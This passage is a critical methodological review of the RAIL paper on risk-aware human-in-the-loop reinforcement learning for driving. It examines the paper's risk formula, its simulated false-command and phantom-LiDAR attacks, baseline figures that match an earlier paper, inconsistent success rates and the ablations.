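In the LiDAR cue r₃, m measures how far the 72 distance readings lie from their clean average, allowing for how they normally vary together. The constants μ and δ centre and scale m.

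The risk score combines the cues:

R = 1 − (1 − 0.3r₁)(1 − 0.4r₂)(1 − 0.3r₃)

If each weighted cue were an independent probability of danger, R would be the probability that at least one of the dangers was real.

### Choosing a shield and training the policy

When R exceeds 0.3, RAIL picks one of several shields, such as a steering guard, a brake bias or a speed cap. A contextual bandit makes the choice. This is a simple learning method that picks an option to suit the situation and learns only from the result of that pick. Each shield k has a set of learned weights θₖ, which give it a score zₖ = θₖ·c for the current cues c. The probability of picking it is

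pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Three shields with scores of 1.4, 0.2 and 1.0 would have probabilities of 51%, 15% and 34%. RAIL then blends the chosen shield's command with the policy's. It smooths the risk score and limits how fast the blend can change.

The bandit counts its choice as a success if the operator doesn't take over within a set time, and it subtracts a small penalty for changing the policy's command. By this rule, a crash without a takeover also counts as a success. The shield therefore learns to avoid takeovers more directly than crashes, which matters when takeovers are also one of the test's main measures.

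The policy learns with SAC. Its reward penalises violations and takeovers, and it also favours low risk even when nothing goes wrong. Training replays a step more often if the value estimate was badly wrong, the risk was high or the operator took over. This is a sensible way to use scarce human corrections, because much of the training then goes to the few seconds that matter most. The shield is active throughout training.

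### Testing the risk formula

As printed, the curvature cue never falls below 0.5, because σ(0) is 0.5, although Wasif and colleagues write that it is near zero when the car follows its route closely. The score therefore can't fall below 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Yet they report average scores of 0.12 for two ablations, which are tests with one component removed or changed. For a third, which gives the cues equal weights and so raises the minimum to 0.167, they report 0.16. Smoothing can't explain these averages unless the smoothed score starts from zero and rises very slowly.

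The table shows the printed formula's output in several situations. These values hold if μ is the clean average of m, so that an ordinary LiDAR reading produces a cue of 0.5, and if κ_max corresponds to full steering.

| Situation | Curvature cue | Collision cue | LiDAR cue | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Ordinary driving, nothing near | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.278 |
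| Steering off by half its maximum | 0.62 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.308 |
| Collision imminent | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.567 |
| Every cue at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.706 |

A severe steering error raises the score by only 0.03, so the score barely reflects the fault that the curvature cue is meant to detect. The software may well use a shifted curve that starts near zero, as the written description implies. That would remove the contradiction, but a steering error on an empty road with normal LiDAR readings then couldn't activate the shield. A single cue can't contribute more than its weight, so the score would reach 0.3 at most, and the shield acts only above 0.3. Only the collision cue, with its weight of 0.4, could activate the shield alone.

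The stated reason for using this formula is also doubtful. Wasif and colleagues say that adding up the cues underestimates risk and that the formula avoids this. With the same weights, however, the formula never gives a higher score than addition. For three cues of 0.5, the weighted sum is 0.5, while the formula gives 0.42. Nobody could reproduce the reported scores from the formula as printed, but these problems don't show that the software works badly.

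### The two attacks

The first attack imitates false messages on the Controller Area Network (CAN), the wiring through which a car's control units communicate. The simulation contains no such network. Instead, the attack adds a constant error to either the steering or the acceleration, after the policy and before the shield:

u = sat( a + η )

Here a is the policy's command, η is the error, and sat keeps the result within the permitted range. The error can reach half the full scale. It lasts five seconds and recurs every 30 seconds, with a random start, direction and choice of signal.

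The largest error turns the wheels by 0.175 radians, or 10 degrees. At RAIL's average clean-run speed of 22.8 kilometres per hour, an uncorrected error of that size would move a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase 0.85 metres sideways in about 0.8 seconds, enough to cross a typical lane line. In the experiment described earlier, even drivers who expected a steering failure took longer than that to respond. The attack therefore tests mainly the policy and the shield when the errors are largest, though weaker errors leave the operator some time to respond.

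The second attack overwrites a group of neighbouring LiDAR beams with short distances, so that a solid object seems to be 4 metres ahead, with up to half a metre of sideways jitter. Its bursts have the same timing as the first attack's. At its average speed, the car needs 5 metres to stop under full braking, so it can't stop before reaching the place where the object first appears. Wasif and colleagues don't specify whether the object then moves with the car or stays in one place on the road. This matters because the collision cue depends on the closing speed, and an object that stays 4 metres ahead for the whole burst behaves like a car travelling at the same speed.

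Both attacks suit RAIL's design, which has a curvature cue for steering errors and a LiDAR cue for false readings. A delayed signal or an object missing from the readings would have been a harder test, because RAIL has no cue designed specifically for either. It is also unclear whether RAIL's training included these attacks.

### What the clean results show

The table gives the clean MetaDrive results for five of the methods, with standard deviations between runs.

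| Method | Violations in training | Return | Violations per test episode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 2,780 | 384.56 ± 37.5 | 0.87 ± 1.47 | 0.83 ± 0.32 |
| PPO | 27,510 | 305.41 ± 14.23 | 4.12 ± 1.24 | 0.67 ± 0.12 |
| HACO | 30.05 | 350.01 ± 9.72 | 0.78 ± 0.85 | 0.83 ± 0.07 |
| HAIM-DRL | 29.84 | 354.34 ± 11.08 | 0.76 ± 0.28 | 0.85 ± 0.03 |
| RAIL | 29.07 | 360.65 ± 23.06 | 0.75 ± 0.03 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |

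RAIL's return is 6.31 points higher than HAIM-DRL's. With five runs each, the standard error of that difference is

√( 23.06²/5 + 11.08²/5 ) ≈ 11.4

so the gap is about half a standard error. A gap of about two would be reasonable evidence of a real difference. The success rates are equal and the violation rates differ by 0.01, so the clean results give no reason to prefer RAIL to HAIM-DRL.

The results support Wasif and colleagues' further claim that RAIL is much safer than PPO, but not their claim that it is much safer than SAC. RAIL and SAC differ by 0.12 violations per episode, less than a fifth of a standard error, and SAC had the higher return.

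RAIL does look more consistent. Its violation rate varies by only 0.03 between runs, compared with 0.28 for HAIM-DRL. If the two figures are comparable, the difference is too large to attribute to chance, and it would matter to someone who can train only one policy.

### The same figures in two papers

They may not be comparable. In MetaDrive, all the average results Wasif and colleagues give for the human driver and the twelve baselines are the same as those in Huang and colleagues' 2024 paper on HAIM-DRL. Both papers even give the same impossible standard deviation of 0.79 for SAC-Lag's success rate. The CARLA results for PPO, HACO and HAIM-DRL also match.

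New runs rarely match earlier results this closely. When Huang and colleagues compared HAIM-DRL with methods that Li and colleagues had tested for HACO, most of the averages changed. For example, SAC's return fell from 386.77 to 384.56, and PPO-Lag's violations per episode rose from 1.18 to 3.28.

The two descriptions of the experiments also differ.

| | RAIL paper | HAIM-DRL paper |
|---|---|---|
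| Distance readings | 72 | 240 |
| Runs per method | Five | Five for most baselines, three for HACO and HAIM-DRL, one for HG-DAgger and IWR |
| Settings | One shared set, chosen by grid search | Separate settings for each method |
| What counts as a violation | Collisions and lane departures | Collisions with vehicles and obstacles |

Wasif and colleagues state that every baseline used the same observation encoder and seeds as RAIL, but they don't explain why the averages match those from a different set-up. Until they do, readers can't treat the clean table as a comparison under equal conditions.

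In the RAIL tests, a collision or road departure ends the episode, and a successful episode contains neither. RAIL succeeded in 85% of episodes, so these events account for at most 0.15 of its 0.75 violations per episode. The rest, at least 0.60 per episode, must be lane departures that didn't end the drive. HAIM-DRL's 0.76 violations per episode are all collisions, by its own paper's definition. If both definitions of a violation are accurate, RAIL collided far less often than HAIM-DRL, even though their violation figures are nearly equal.

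The comparison of harsh acceleration is just as uncertain. HAIM-DRL has two printed rates, 0.0023 and 0.023, and it is unclear which is correct. RAIL's rate of 0.0027 is slightly worse than the first and about eight times better than the second. Wasif and colleagues describe training curves in which RAIL reaches the lowest level on every measure, which fits 0.023 but not the 0.0023 in their own table.

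The standard deviation of RAIL's own training violations, 11.36, also matches the figure that Li and colleagues reported for HACO in 2022. One matching number could easily be a coincidence.

### Rates that add up to more than one

The attack results cover only PPO, HACO, HAIM-DRL and RAIL, all in MetaDrive, so the paper contains no evidence that RAIL withstands attacks better than the safe reinforcement learning, offline or imitation baselines.

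By the rule given earlier, a policy's success rate and attack success rate should add up to 1.01 at most.

| Policy | Attack success, false commands | Sum with success rate | Attack success, phantom obstacle | Sum with success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| HACO | 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.29 | 1.03 |
| HAIM-DRL | 0.65 | 1.27 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| RAIL | 0.34 | 1.02 | 0.11 | 0.91 |

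Four of the eight sums are too high, two of them by a wide margin.

The paper's second definition, the three-second rule for blaming a crash on a burst, doesn't explain this. The rule could make the attack success rate a share of bursts instead of episodes, but the sum still couldn't exceed 1. A crash ends the episode, so an episode can contain only one successful burst, and every attacked episode contains at least one burst. The rate per burst therefore can't be higher than the rate per episode.

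The success rate may also cover all episodes, while the attack success rate covers only those in which a burst occurred. At most 56% of HACO's episodes could then have contained a burst, because failures in 75% of those episodes would already account for all of HACO's failures. With a burst every 30 seconds, this would require many very short drives or a rule that exempted some episodes from bursts.

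The car might also count as having arrived even if it crashed or left the road and then returned with the operator's help. This would contradict the paper's definition of success.

Finally, the two rates may come from separate sets of runs, with success measured with an operator present and attack success measured without one. All eight pairs of figures fit this explanation. HACO would then fail in at least 75% of attacked episodes when driving alone and succeed in 58% with an operator. But the paper does not describe the tests this way, and the figures could still contain a misprint.

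### The case for RAIL

RAIL has the lowest attack success rate and the lowest takeover rate under both attacks. If the same counting rule applies to all four policies, the ranking holds whatever the explanation for the problem with the sums.

These gaps are also much larger than those in the clean results. Under false commands, attack success was 0.34 for RAIL, 48% lower than the 0.65 for HAIM-DRL. RAIL also needed takeovers in half as many episodes as HAIM-DRL under false commands, and in less than a fifth as many with the phantom obstacle. The number of independent episodes per policy needed for an 80% chance of detecting each difference can be calculated with the formula given earlier.

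| Difference between RAIL and HAIM-DRL | Episodes needed per policy |
|---|---|
| Takeovers, false commands | 25 |
| Attack success, false commands | 37 |
| Takeovers, phantom obstacle | 68 |
| Attack success, phantom obstacle | 250 |
| Success rate, false commands | 990 |

Even a modest test could therefore have detected the first three. The calculation leaves out differences between training seeds and between operators, and including them would raise the numbers.

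The takeover rates also limit how often each car could have arrived without help, which the success rates alone don't show. Under false commands, HAIM-DRL needed a takeover in 74% of episodes, so it arrived unaided in at most 26%. HACO arrived unaided in at most 10%. RAIL succeeded in 68% and needed a takeover in 37%, so it arrived unaided in at least 31%, even if every takeover happened in a successful episode. If the success and takeover rates describe the same episodes, RAIL therefore arrived unaided more often than either of the other human-taught policies. This is the best evidence for RAIL in the paper, though its lead over HAIM-DRL may be as small as five percentage points.

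This lead can't be credited to the training method, because the paper describes no shield for the other three policies and reports no test of RAIL without one.

The takeover rates also depend on the operator, but the paper doesn't report how many people took part, how experienced they were, what they saw, or whether they knew which policy was driving. It also doesn't make clear whether a person or a program took over in the attacked runs. An operator who knew that RAIL had a shield might reasonably have waited longer before intervening.

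Wasif and colleagues conclude that fewer takeovers mean a lower burden on the operator, but they didn't measure workload, which they plan to do in future work. They also don't report how many of RAIL's 30,000 training steps the operator drove. Both Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues report this for their methods, so RAIL can't be compared with those methods on human effort either.

### CARLA and the ablations

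In CARLA, RAIL trained for 8,000 steps and reached a success rate of 0.41, compared with 0.38 for HAIM-DRL and 0.35 for both HACO and PPO. Its return of 1,609.70 was also the highest. But it had 12.38 safety violations, more than HACO's 12.14 and HAIM-DRL's 11.25, and the paper's discussion covers only the return and the success rate. RAIL's three-point lead in success is as hard to confirm as HAIM-DRL's lead over HACO, because the results include no measure of spread.

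The CARLA policy received a top-down map of the scene. The LiDAR cue needs 72 distance readings, and it is unclear what replaced them in CARLA. The CARLA tests included neither attack, so their results apply only to clean driving.

In MetaDrive, Wasif and colleagues removed or changed one part of RAIL at a time.

| Version | Success rate | Violations per episode | Harsh-acceleration rate | Average risk score | Speed (km/h) |
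|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RAIL | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.0027 | 0.15 | 22.8 |
| No curvature cue | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.0140 | 0.17 | 22.7 |
| No collision cue | 0.67 | 1.02 | 0.0220 | 0.12 | 22.5 |
| No LiDAR cue | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.0049 | 0.15 | 23.3 |
| Fixed shields, no bandit | 0.79 | 1.10 | 0.0180 | 0.16 | 19.7 |
| Equal cue weights | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.0056 | 0.16 | 20.4 |
| No penalty for using the shield | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.0044 | 0.12 | 16.6 |

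The collision cue matters most. Removing it lowers the success rate by 18 points, well beyond RAIL's usual variation of 7 points between runs. Most of the other drops in success are small enough to be due to chance, especially if each version ran only once. In the last row, which removes the penalty for using the shield, the car drove about a quarter more slowly, had slightly fewer violations and reached its destination less often.

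The row for full RAIL repeats the clean results, so these appear to be clean tests. They don't show which parts protect the car during an attack. The LiDAR cue makes almost no difference here, but it is meant to detect false readings, and clean runs contain none. Testing whether it works would require repeating the phantom-obstacle attack without it. The curvature cue would need the same kind of test with false commands.

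### The later version

Wasif and colleagues posted this paper on 16 January 2026, when it was under review for ICRA, a robotics conference. A later version, *RAIL* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026), appeared in August at VehicleSec, a symposium on vehicle security. Its abstract renames the risk score the Intrusion Risk Index and describes the same three cues, choice of shields and two attacks.

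They report that RAIL reduces attack success by up to 48%, which matches the January drop from 0.65 to 0.34. They also report that takeovers under attack fall by more than 50%. In the January results, takeovers were exactly 50% lower than with HAIM-DRL under false commands and 82% lower with the phantom obstacle.

The August abstract's claim that RAIL "matches expert-level success" is harder to reconcile with the earlier figures. In January, the human expert succeeded in every episode and RAIL in 85%, and the expert had 0.03 violations per episode, compared with RAIL's 0.75. Unless the August experiments produced much better results, "expert" can't refer to the human driver.

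In its *VehicleSec '26 Call for Papers*, USENIX asks authors whose work involves human subjects to disclose whether an ethics review took place and to discuss how they handled ethical concerns. The January paper, which also lacks information about the operators, contains no such statement.

Neither the January paper nor the symposium's page for the later version links to any code, and the authors do not seem to have replied publicly about the matching baselines or the sums above 1. Anyone rebuilding RAIL from the January paper would have to choose the time scale in the collision cue, the rule that turns risk into the shield's share of control, exactly what each shield does, and the sizes of the reward penalties. If the rebuilt version behaved differently, that would therefore not show that the original results were wrong. The per-episode logs would be more useful, because a reader could use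 them to check which episodes each rate covers and how many of RAIL's arrivals needed a takeover.
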